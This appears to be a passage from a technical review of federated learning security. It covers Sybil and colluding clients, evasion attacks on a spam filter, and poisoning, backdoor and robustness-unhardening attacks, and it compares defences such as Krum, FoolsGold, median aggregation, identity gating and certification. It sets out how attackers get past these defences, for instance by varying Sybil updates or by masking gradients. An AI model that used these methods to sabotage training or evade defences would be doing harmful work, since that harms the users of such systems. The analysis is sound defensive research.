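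pFedDef's reversal probably happened because clients with uneven data train on adversarial examples unlike those they will face. This explanation could also apply to the FAT models of Xiong and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect with FAT. A provider that uses adversarial training therefore can't assume that differences between its users' data will protect them.

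### Several identities with varied data

Kim and colleagues gave their three colluding clients data from different distributions. Using more of these clients strengthened the attack on FedEM but not on pFedDef. However, they didn't compare this group with three clients holding similar data, and a single FedEM client could have run the same attack. The idea that identities with varied data reach more victims than copies of one client is therefore an inference from the findings on data similarity.

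Suppose a system has three equally common types of user and three classes of data. Each type has 80% of its data in a different class and 10% in each of the other two. An attacker's client is then at distance 0 from victims of its own type and 1.4 from the rest. Fifty copies of that client would still be at distance 1.4 from two thirds of the victims, but one client of each type would give the attacker an exact match for every victim. She doesn't need to know a victim's type if she can send three versions of her message, one crafted on each client's model. Merging the data of all three types into one evenly mixed set would give a less precise match, at a distance of about 0.93 from every victim.

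This advantage exists only where a single client's attack often fails. Against undefended FedProx, one client already fools nearly every victim. Even in a defended system, the moderate correlations suggest that matching class proportions would help only somewhat.

The attacker may not need several identities to match those proportions either. A client with enough examples of every class could select subsets that imitate each type of user, then train a separate model on each, starting from the shared weights. More identities would help mainly by providing data she can't imitate, such as the content of other people's mail, and only if they are compromised devices. Comparing several compromised clients with one client that reuses its own data this way would show how much the additional identities contribute.

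## Fake clients that corrupt training, and defences based on identity

The colluders in the preceding experiments trained honestly and then attacked the finished model. An adversary with many clients can also corrupt the model during training, and most defences against Sybils are designed for that case.

### Scrambled labels

Kim and colleagues had 10 of their 40 clients scramble the labels of their CIFAR-10 photographs before training. They then measured accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the test didn't measure resistance to evasion. Models trained with FedAvg and FedEM became less accurate. Those trained with FAT and pFedDef lost less accuracy, which Kim and colleagues attribute to adversarial training getting models used to abnormal data. They plot the results but don't give the numbers.

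Scrambling labels is a fairly mild attack. If all the clients had similar data and the ten attackers chose labels at random, 77.5% of the ship photographs would still have the label "ship" ($0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.1$), and each wrong label would appear on only 2.5% of them. A model fitted to all the data would still learn the right label. The attack is more dangerous when data is uneven, because the attackers may hold most of the photographs of one class. It also requires no coordination, since ten attackers acting independently would do the same damage. Although Kim and colleagues call these clients Sybils, they are ordinary members of the 40 clients and have real photographs, so they are more like compromised clients.

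A server running FedAvg or FAT can switch to robust aggregation as a defence. FedEM and pFedDef average several component models separately, and Kim and colleagues warn that the usual robust aggregation rules may not suit these methods. One likely difficulty is that honest clients' updates to a component differ widely, depending on how much of their data belongs to it, so a rule that rejects outliers could exclude some of them. Without such a rule, a few clients may be able to wreck the components by sending very large random updates.

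Kim and colleagues ran this test separately from their three-client ensemble attack, and the two results can't be added together to predict what an adversary who did both would achieve.

### Krum and the trimmed mean

The trimmed mean treats each model weight separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that weight, drops the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest, and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients it expects. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value.

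Krum compares whole updates. For each update $u_i$ it finds the $n-f-2$ closest of the $n$ updates, a set written $\mathcal{N}_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the new model and discards the others. Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

Suppose five clients send the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 50 for a single weight, and the server expects one attacker. The plain average is 11.02. The trimmed mean drops 1.0 and 50 and gives 1.37. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score, which is 1.2 with a score of $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$.

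These rules work only while the attackers are a minority. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, which ensures that at least two of the neighbours counted for any malicious update are honest, so a group of Sybils can't get a good score merely by sending identical updates. Once the Sybils outnumber the honest clients, the rules keep the Sybils' updates and discard the honest ones.

Krum also discards a lot of honest work because it keeps only one update. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the rules on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit and then averages as usual, also reached 86.6% and requires much less computation than Krum.

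### How FoolsGold recognises Sybils

FoolsGold is a defence that doesn't require an honest majority. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed it on the assumption that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data. They published it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) and again in a 2020 conference paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*.

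One experiment showed how few Sybils an attack can need. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, each holding all the examples of a different digit. A Sybil then joined with pictures of ones labelled as sevens, and the trained model classified 36% of ones as sevens. With two Sybils, it misclassified 96% of ones this way, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two Sybils were enough because only one honest client had any ones. Likewise, a spammer trying to get one kind of advertisement past a filter has to outweigh only the users who receive and label that kind.

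FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over time and measures the cosine of the angle between every two totals. Take one honest client and two Sybils:

| Client | Total of its updates | Highest similarity to another client | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.28 | 1 |
| First Sybil | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Second Sybil | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0 |

All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine between the two Sybils' vectors is $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/25 = 0.96$. The honest client's vector has a cosine of 0.28 with the first Sybil's and 0 with the second's.

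FoolsGold first sets a client's weight to one minus its highest similarity to any other client, which would give the honest client 0.72 and each Sybil 0.04. The honest client loses weight only because it happens to resemble a Sybil. FoolsGold corrects for this with a step called pardoning, which reduces a client's similarity to any other client that has a higher maximum similarity. The honest client's similarity of 0.28 becomes $0.28 \times 0.28/0.96 \approx 0.08$, and its weight rises to 0.92. FoolsGold then scales the weights so that the largest is 1, which leaves the Sybils at about 0.044.

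At that weight, 23 Sybils would together have as much influence as the honest client. The last step therefore pushes weights near 0 or 1 all the way to the end of the scale:

$$\alpha \;\to\; \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$$

For the Sybils this gives −2.6, which FoolsGold raises to 0. FoolsGold then moves the model by (4, −3), whereas plain averaging would have moved it by (3.7, 1.3), which in the second coordinate is the opposite direction from the honest client's update.

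In their most extreme test, Fung and colleagues attacked a system of ten honest clients with 990 Sybils. The defence stopped the attack only when it included its last step. They also varied how much data the clients had in common, and with five Sybils and ten honest clients, the attack rate stayed below 1% on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the clients were Sybils, even though it was given their exact number.

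FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, which has no accomplices sending similar updates. On a network-traffic dataset, it also wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the lone attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum configured for one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time.

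In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over FedAvg on CIFAR-10, but they doubt that it suits large systems because it compares every client with every other. Fifty clients make 1,225 pairs, and 100,000 clients make about five billion. In a system with millions of phones, each client also takes part so rarely that it has hardly any history to compare.

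### Defences that need to see the updates

Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold all require the server to inspect individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents this. A provider may therefore have to choose between keeping users' updates private and checking them for sabotage.

Differential privacy reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Each client adds random noise to its update so that nobody can infer much about its data. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, found that malicious clients can disguise harmful changes to their updates as privacy noise, which slowed training even when the server used Krum or the trimmed mean. They propose that clients report the model's loss on their own data, so that the server can exclude updates linked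 to high losses. The method worked in their tests, but a malicious client could report a false loss.

### Admitting only verified hospitals

Another approach is to check who the clients are. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested this for hospitals, which public authorities already license. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks that a hospital is genuine and signs a digital credential for it. In every round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update in a blockchain registry that accepts entries only from holders of a valid credential. The server ignores any update that doesn't match an accepted fingerprint.

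The model uses seven facts about an admission, such as the patient's age and number of diagnoses, to predict whether the patient died in hospital. The data are 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, divided unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. Either 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined from the tenth round, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants respectively.

2% of the admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be 98% accurate. Tertulino and colleagues therefore report the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, the AUC was about 0.87 with plain averaging and 0.89 with the median.

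In the simplest attack, all Sybils sent the same random update. The AUC of plain averaging fell to 0.83 with 17% Sybils and to 0.57 with 33%. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum withstood the attack at both of these levels but failed at 50%. At that level, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same risk. Norm clipping, a form of norm bounding that uses the median length of the updates as its limit, withstood the attack at 50% but failed at 60%. FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.89 throughout.

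Krum fails when 50% of participants are Sybils because of how it scores updates. With 20 participants, it can be set to tolerate at most eight attackers, and it then scores each update by its distance from its ten nearest neighbours. A Sybil's update has nine neighbours at distance zero, the other Sybils' identical updates, and one distant honest neighbour. An honest hospital's update also has one distant neighbour, from a Sybil, but its nine honest neighbours differ from it slightly, so it gets a worse score.

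In a second attack, the Sybils trained normally on real records, but with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals. As a result, their updates were roughly the same size as honest ones.

| Defence | AUC, 33% Sybils | AUC, 50% Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Norm clipping | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
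| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate with FedAvg | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An AUC of 0.11 is much worse than guessing. Reversing the model's ranking would give 0.89, so the model that Krum selected had learned to separate the classes as well as an honest one, but ranked them in the wrong order.

### When Sybils no longer look alike

FoolsGold has the best figures in that table, but it failed when the Sybils' updates varied. The honest hospitals all learn from similar links between illness and death, so their updates partly resemble one another. Once the Sybils' updates were less alike than the hospitals', FoolsGold misidentified the hospitals as the colluders. With five Sybils, it had shifted all the weight to them by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.46.

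Fung and colleagues expected variation to weaken an attack, since updates that point in different directions contribute less to a common goal. They found that attackers who knew the defence and kept the similarity between their updates very low would need at least ten Sybils for every honest client they had to outweigh, compared with just over one under plain averaging. But their attackers wanted the model to make a particular mistake, such as reading ones as sevens. The attackers in the hospital study only wanted to ruin the model, and updates that point in different directions do that equally well. Similarity is therefore more useful for detecting targeted attacks than untargeted ones.

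Krum kept its normal accuracy even when varied Sybils made up half of the participants, because the Sybils didn't form a tight cluster. But it failed against identical Sybils at the same share, so a server can't rely on it either. Every defence based on the content of updates failed in at least one of the tests with 50% Sybils, and an adversary who knows which defence the server uses can choose an attack accordingly.

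### What the identity gate stops

The gate kept the AUC at about 0.87 however many Sybils there were and whatever they sent. During training, the registry rejected all 15,785 entries that Sybils tried to make. This confirms that the software works, but the steady AUC is guaranteed by the design, because a model can't learn from updates that the server never uses. The system's security then depends on whoever issues the credentials. If a careless licensing board gives them to hospitals that don't exist, Sybils can join the training again, although the registry would show who had been admitted.

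Tertulino and colleagues point out that ordinary security certificates, checked by the server, would keep Sybils out as well as the blockchain does, with negligible overhead. The blockchain adds a public record that hospitals can inspect without trusting whoever runs the server. Using it increased training time by about 1% in the local test. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assume, fees for a round with ten hospitals would be about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

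The gate can't stop a genuine hospital from sabotaging the model. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, the gate with plain averaging ended with AUCs of 0.89, 0.87 and 0.48 in three runs. When the two largest did so, the AUCs were 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20. Replacing the average with the median kept the AUC at 0.89 in both cases. The two defences work well together because the gate limits the number of attackers and the median can handle a few.

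This is good evidence for combining them, but the test was easy. The malicious hospitals had no particular target, reported their sizes truthfully and didn't adapt to the defence. The ten hospitals were also created by dividing one hospital system's records, and real hospitals may differ more in how they record data. Honest updates would then vary more, and the median would be less able to separate sabotage from ordinary differences.

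Identity checks suit hospitals because there are few of them and somebody already keeps a list, but no such list exists for a mail program with millions of users. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that admission controls often cause friction or depend on invitations, which discourages people from joining. Fung and colleagues assume that an adversary can get past account verification by creating accounts or taking over real ones.

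### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that research on poisoning exaggerates the danger because it assumes far too many malicious clients. Leading attacks assume up to 25%. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tested much smaller shares against plain averaging, with these effects on accuracy:

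| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is fair for data poisoning but overstates robustness to model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. For Gboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which is many to compromise but far fewer than 250 million. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation, even 1% of malicious clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one point, and norm bounding protected as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

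Cao and Gong reply that an attacker doesn't have to break into any phones, because it can add fake clients. In their experiments, fake clients significantly lowered the model's accuracy even when the server used classical defences and norm clipping. Mozaffari and colleagues rank this attack among the cheapest, since the fake clients know only the shared model that the server sends them.

The number of fake clients an attacker needs depends on the size of the system. To make up a tenth of all clients, an attacker would need about 111 million fakes in a system with a billion real clients, but only about 1,100 in one with 10,000, which one person could register if nobody checks. The shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues call unrealistic for Gboard are therefore quite plausible for a small open app.

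Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that both kinds of attacker face practical obstacles. Controlling 20% of a million clients means coordinating 200,000 infected devices, which is costly and easy to detect, while fake clients have to get past verification. *XFED* instead proposes malware that sabotages training on each device without any communication between devices, and reports that it defeats eight defences. The lack of communication makes such an attack easier to hide, but the malware still has to infect enough devices.

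Some recent experiments assume even larger shares of attackers than those Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, start with 50 clients, 20 of them malicious, and let each malicious client create five Sybils, so 120 of the 150 participants (80%) are attackers. An attack's success under these conditions is weak evidence that it would work in a large system. The 25% in the test by Kim and colleagues is lower, but it also fits a small federation better than a big mail service.

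The studies disagree about how dangerous poisoning is in small federations of organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against plain averaging, and consider model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In the hospital study, a single member with reversed outcomes ruined one of three runs. That member was the largest of ten, so it had the most weight in the average, and the ruined run would have had a below-average AUC of 0.83 even without the attack. Contracts may make such attacks rare, but the hospital study suggests that plain averaging offers little protection when they happen.

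### A client that trains honestly

A spammer who plans an evasion attack wants a good filter, because her copy is more useful to her the closer it is to everyone else's. Her update is close to its neighbours, so it passes Krum, and the trimmed mean treats her values like any other client's. FoolsGold does not flag her as a Sybil, because she has her own mail and her own history. She can truthfully report a low loss if the server requests it, and her genuine credential passes the identity check.

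Fifty Sybils that train honestly on the same mail might still be detected, because their updates would be alike. FoolsGold would reduce their weights to zero, which would keep them from influencing the model, but the spammer needs only to receive it. All these defences control what clients send to the server, but an evasion attack depends on getting the model from the server.

The identity gate designed by Tertulino and colleagues filters updates, and their threat model assumes that the adversary can obtain the current model anyway. A stricter gate could help by also withholding the model from unverified clients, so that Sybils received no copies. In a personalised system where each account receives a different model, the adversary could then obtain only as many models as it has verified members. Under FedAvg, every client receives the same model, so one verified member would be enough to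 obtain it.

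## Training sabotage that weakens a model against later evasion

A spammer who trains honestly gets past every check on updates, but the filter she receives may be hard to fool if other users have hardened it with adversarial training. If she controls a few clients, she can undo that hardening before training ends, so that her doctored messages later get through to everybody. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) call this adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU) in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Four of the five researchers had already worked together on the internal evasion experiments, and they reused much of the set-up.

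### Less robustness at the same clean accuracy

The attackers want weights $\theta$ that make the model's loss on attacked inputs as high as possible, while its loss on ordinary inputs stays below a limit $H$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \quad \text{with } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] \le H$$

This objective is the same as in adversarial training, except that the outer problem is maximised instead of minimised. The limit $H$ hides the sabotage from anyone who checks only clean accuracy. Weights that combine high clean accuracy with weak robustness are easy to find, because an ordinary FedAvg model is already accurate on unaltered photographs and has almost no robustness to PGD.

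In the first test, a single client replaced a FAT-trained model with a non-robust one. The federation had 40 clients for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for Fake News.

| Data | Clean accuracy, honest FAT | Clean accuracy, after ARU | Adversarial accuracy, honest FAT | Adversarial accuracy, after ARU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 85.0% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
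| CelebA | 80.9% | 82.2% | 51.6% | 0.1% |
| Fake News | 72.8% | 78.6% | 38.0% | 5.6% |

On three of the four data sets, the attack raised clean accuracy, so the model would have appeared to improve if the server monitored only that metric. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the attack reverses that loss.

The 42.7% for honest FAT is higher than the 30% in the internal evasion study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The attacker's budget is smaller here (4 instead of 4.5), and other settings may differ.

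The lone attacker in this test already owned a non-robust model, which Kim and colleagues consider unrealistic. In a more realistic version, the colluders train the current robust model further on their own data until it loses its robustness. Groups of one to five clients did this within a few rounds. Smaller groups produced models that overfitted more and lost more clean accuracy, so additional clients make the sabotage harder to notice.

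To replace the average of 40 equally weighted clients, a lone attacker also has to send a change about 40 times as large as the one it wants, while ten attackers working together each need to send a change only about four times as large.

### Sudden and gradual attacks on robust aggregation

Robust aggregation stopped the sudden attack by one client because it discards a single enormous update. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy was 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, about the same as without an attack. On CelebA it was 46.5% and 48.1%, a loss of three to five points.

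The attackers can instead move the model a little in each round. This works because most layers of the robust and non-robust models produce very similar outputs for the same input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Moving the weights step by step from the robust model to the non-robust one lowers robustness gradually and keeps clean accuracy high, so no single update has to stand out.

The next table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of the gradual attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%. The second column covers the case where all 40 clients take part in every round. The last column shows the hybrid defence that Kim and colleagues propose.

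| Attackers out of 40 | Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Every row has more attackers than values trimmed at each end, so some of the attackers' values can survive even if all of them lie on the same side. The table therefore describes a server that has underestimated the number of attackers. Trimming ten values at each end would be a fairer test against ten attackers. The attackers also changed the pace of the attack between rows, so the differences in results don't come from trimming alone.

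The median, which is the extreme case of trimming, resisted the attack much better. The attack defeated it only when more than half of the clients were malicious, although smaller groups also reduced robustness slightly. When the server used the trimmed mean, two cruder attacks, label flipping and random updates, reduced robustness less than ARU did. The accompanying software also includes Krum, but the paper gives no results for it.

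The hybrid uses the median for the 5 of the network's 21 layers in which robust and non-robust models differ most, and the trimmed mean for the rest. When Kim and colleagues put the non-robust versions of these five layers into the robust CelebA model, adversarial accuracy fell from 51.6% to 10.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 76.6%. Much of the model's robustness therefore seems to depend on these layers. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the same swap cut clean accuracy from 80.5% to 57.2%.

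Even with the hybrid, final adversarial accuracy was at best little more than half of what it was with only honest clients. The trimmed mean, like the median, requires the server to inspect individual updates, so the hybrid lacks the privacy advantage it is supposed to have over the full median. Kim and colleagues mistakenly class the trimmed mean as a linear function of the updates that doesn't expose individual clients. A server that can run the hybrid can also run the full median, which gave better protection.

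### What the median costs honest clients

The median has a different drawback, which affects honest clients that are in a minority. Kim and colleagues compared two federations with about the same total number of adversarial examples. In the first, all 40 clients turned 40% of their data into adversarial examples. In the second, only 15 clients produced any, which means that they had to alter nearly all of their data. The model's robustness was 14% lower in the second federation with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median. (The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages or percentage points.)

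The likely reason is that the 15 clients doing the hardening look like outliers. If robustness requires a certain weight to rise, and those 15 clients send +1 while the other 25 send 0, the plain average is 0.375. Averaging after dropping the eight highest and eight lowest values gives 0.29. The median is 0, which removes the honest minority's contribution entirely, just as it would an attacker's.

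This is a problem for any system in which a few powerful devices harden the model for the rest, as in pFedDef's robustness propagation. It can also affect users with unusual data, whose updates also differ from the majority's. The paper concludes that ARU can be even more effective in such settings. That is plausible, but the comparison as described involves no attackers, so it supports only the claim that robust aggregation by itself weakens the hardening.

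### Sabotage that passes a robustness test

A server with some data of its own can catch ARU more simply by running PGD on each new model and rejecting any whose adversarial accuracy collapses. Kim and colleagues test only aggregation rules, so their results don't apply to such a server. Honest clients could also report the collapse, because under FAT they regularly attack the model to produce their training examples.

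Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, had already assumed a server that runs this test, and used two methods to look for sabotage that would pass it. The first plants a backdoor whose trigger is a striped pattern faint enough to stay within the perturbation limit that adversarial training is meant to cover. The second masks the gradient by making the model's outputs so extreme that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD relies on that gradient, so it fails to find the nearby inputs that would still fool the model. An attacker who knows how the masking works can recover the gradient.

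The experiments divided the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset and CIFAR-10 among 500 clients, 175 of them malicious. Five random clients took part in each round, and the server combined their updates by taking the median. The attackers waited for a round near the end of training in which at least three of the five clients were malicious.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Certified accuracy | Certified loss |
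|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.15 |
| MNIST, masked gradient | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% | 8,500 |
| MNIST, backdoor | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.7% | 40.2% | 60% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, masked gradient | 78.4% | 44.2% | 0% | 2.1 million |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 74.7% | 32.5% | 41% | 1.1 |

By the usual measurements, the models with masked gradients are more robust than the honest ones. The last two columns expose them.

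### How certification works

PGD searches for a harmful change and may miss it. Certification tries to prove that none exists. An input $x$ counts as certified if the model $f$ gives the same answer $T$ for every input in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$ of radius $\varepsilon$ around it:

$$\arg\max f(x') = T \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

The method can't check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so it passes the whole set through the network at once as a geometric shape called a zonotope. Suppose two values $a$ and $b$ can each lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and a filter computes the score $2a+b$ for "not spam" and $a-b$ for "spam". The first score ranges from 0.3 to 1.5 and the second from −0.4 to 0.4. These ranges overlap, so they don't show by themselves which score is higher. A zonotope also records that both scores depend on the same $a$ and $b$. The difference between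 the scores is $a+2b$, which is always at least 0.3, so "not spam" always scores higher.

In a real network the shape has to be a little larger than the true set of outputs. A successful proof is therefore always valid, but the proof can fail for an input that is safe. With the budgets the models were trained for, it failed for every input, even on the honest models. The certified accuracies in the table use smaller budgets (0.1 instead of 0.25 on MNIST, and 1/255 instead of 8/255 on CIFAR-10). For larger budgets, Zizzo and colleagues use the certified loss, the largest amount by which a wrong class's score might exceed the correct one's. The table gives this loss for the smaller budgets, but the loss also separates honest from sabotaged models at the full budgets.

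They then gave the attackers every advantage, including knowledge of the exact images the server would certify. On MNIST, the attackers tried to match the honest model's certified loss on those images while keeping the hidden weakness. The server used 1,000 images, but the attackers had found no solution for even 500 after 72 hours of computation. The more images they matched, the more robust the model became. On CIFAR-10, they failed to produce a working model.

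These are good results, but the networks were small and the server needed thousands of images of its own. Certifying a single complex image can take a few seconds. The server also compares each model only with the previous round's, and accepts it if its accuracies are at least 90% of the earlier ones and its certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. A model that loses 5% of its accuracy each round passes that test every time, but keeps only about 36% of its original accuracy after 20 rounds. Zizzo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers can't coordinate over several rounds, but attackers do so in the gradual version of ARU. Also comparing each model with the best earlier round would help.

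The attack also depends heavily on the attackers' share of the clients. If attackers control 35% of all clients, they make up at least three of the five randomly chosen clients in about 24% of rounds. With 10%, this happens about once in 120 rounds, and with 1%, about once in 100,000. Larger rounds also make an attacker majority less likely. If the server picked 101 clients instead of five, attackers with 35% of the clients would have a majority in only about one round in a thousand.

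### Reading adversarial accuracy figures

The 30% for FAT and 48% for pFedDef in the internal evasion study come from models that every client trained honestly, so they describe an adversary who does nothing until training is over. Such figures can be too high if the adversary also has clients in the training, and the size of the error depends on the server's aggregation rule. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, FAT's figure falls from 42.7% to 42.3% if the server uses the trimmed mean and to 0.4% if it uses the plain average. How pFedDef would do under ARU is an open question, and it may not still rank above FAT.

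A realistic evaluation would therefore let the attackers take part in training and then measure adversarial accuracy. It should also test attacks other than PGD, the standard one, because the models with masked gradients scored very well against PGD. Transferred attacks are an easy check to add, since they don't need the gradient that the masking hides.

### Does personalisation protect clients from sabotage?

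Personalised clients don't use the shared model as it is, so sabotaging that model might not affect them. Research on backdoors offers some support for this. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two existing backdoor attacks reached clients' personal models under three personalisation methods. Ditto uses a penalty to keep each personal model close to the shared one, FedBN keeps the normalisation layers private, and FedRep keeps the final classifying layers private. In these CIFAR-10 tests, the attackers controlled 10 of 100 clients. The figures are the share of inputs with the trigger that received the attackers' chosen label.

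| Attack | FedAvg | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 81% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
| LF-Attack | 96% | 79% | 45% | 13% |
| Bad-PFL | 100% | 94% | 82% | 98% |

The first two attacks lose strength for several reasons. A penalty carries only part of the backdoor over to the personal models. Neurotoxin worked on the shared model about 93% of the time and on the personal models 73% of the time, averaged over three methods. Without the penalty, its success rate on the personal models dropped to 12%. Private layers never learn to react to the trigger. Fine-tuning on a client's own clean data then erases more of the backdoor. After 45 steps, Neurotoxin's success rate against FedBN fell from 59% to 18%.

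Fan and colleagues' Bad-PFL attack avoids these obstacles by using a trigger that honest clients train their own models to recognise. The trigger adds faint features that the model associates with the chosen class and weakens those of the true class. Further training on clean data doesn't remove the weakness, because clients have to learn these features to classify their own images. Every client with pictures of frogs, for example, has to learn what frogs look like. After the same 45 steps, the attack still worked 80% of the time against FedBN and 97% against FedRep.

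Robust aggregation did not solve the problem either. The median reduced the attack's success rate to 51% with FedBN and 77% with FedRep, but lowered clean accuracy by 6 and 10 points, respectively. Multi-Krum hardly affected the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 14 points. A rule that uses only the sign of each averaged update cut the success rate to between 20% and 24%, but the resulting models classified only about a third of ordinary photographs correctly.

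Bad-PFL is close to an ordinary evasion attack. Its trigger is a small change computed separately for each input, and part of that change comes from a single gradient step like those in PGD. According to the paper, the attack exploits a weakness that models acquire from natural data, so some of its success probably doesn't depend on sabotage. Attacking an honestly trained system with the same trigger would show how much the malicious clients contribute. This matters to defenders because inspecting updates can't find a weakness that comes from honest clients' training.

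In the 2024 conference paper *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different attack, PFedBA, which adjusts the trigger during training so that learning the backdoor aligns with learning the main task. They agree that personalisation dilutes backdoors, but report that PFedBA succeeded against ten personalised federated learning methods and defeated six defences. They warn of a "false sense of security". Fan and colleagues object that PFedBA uses fixed trigger patterns, which make it detectable.

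Both attacks were evaluated by how well a backdoor worked, whereas ARU makes a model vulnerable to evasion in general. They show that personalisation alone doesn't prevent training-time attacks, but not whether it would prevent ARU. Local tuning might even repair some of ARU's damage if clients included adversarial examples in their tuning data.

### Attacks that prepare the way for others

ARU combines an attack during training with an attack afterwards. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of such combinations by Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), defines collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries use the outcome of one attack to improve another. The adversaries may have different goals. For example, one might sabotage the filter and sell that service to several spammers. Three clients who average their perturbations would not qualify, because they carry out a single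 attack together. ARU qualifies even when only one client sabotages the training, if that client coordinates with whoever attacks later.

The survey's method for predicting whether one attack helps another is to look for a factor that the first attack changes and the second depends on. If the first attack changes that factor in the direction that helps the second, collusion should work. For poisoning followed by evasion, the factor is the number of rare kinds of example in the training data. Poisoning adds more of these, and models are easier to fool on rare examples. The survey lists three studies of this pairing.

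The unhardening paper is not among them, and the proposed factor doesn't explain its results. ARU alters the weights that clients send and makes the model easier to fool in general, without adding rare examples to anyone else's data. The survey's rule is correct for ARU, but a defender who followed the survey's explanation would inspect the data and miss the attack. Duddu and colleagues describe the method as heuristic and based on correlations.

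They report one previously unstudied pairing that begins with poisoning, in which the second attack copies a model by querying it. They predicted that poisoning would make copying harder, and their results supported this. With 5% poisoned data on CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy fell from 56% to 35%. Much of this drop is explained by the fall in the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, but the copy's predictions also matched the original's less often (40% of the time instead of 67%).

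Among attacks on finished models, 18 of the 30 possible pairings had not been studied, and the survey tests four of them. Four of the pairings that remain untested end in evasion. In each, the adversary first learns something about the training data, then uses it to train a better surrogate. She might learn whether a record was in the data, a person's sensitive attribute, the data's overall make-up, or the records themselves. The success of colluders who pool their training data suggests that this could work when the model is hidden. In FedEM, an attack that revealed the make-up of the victim's data could help a malicious client estimate the victim's mixing proportions.

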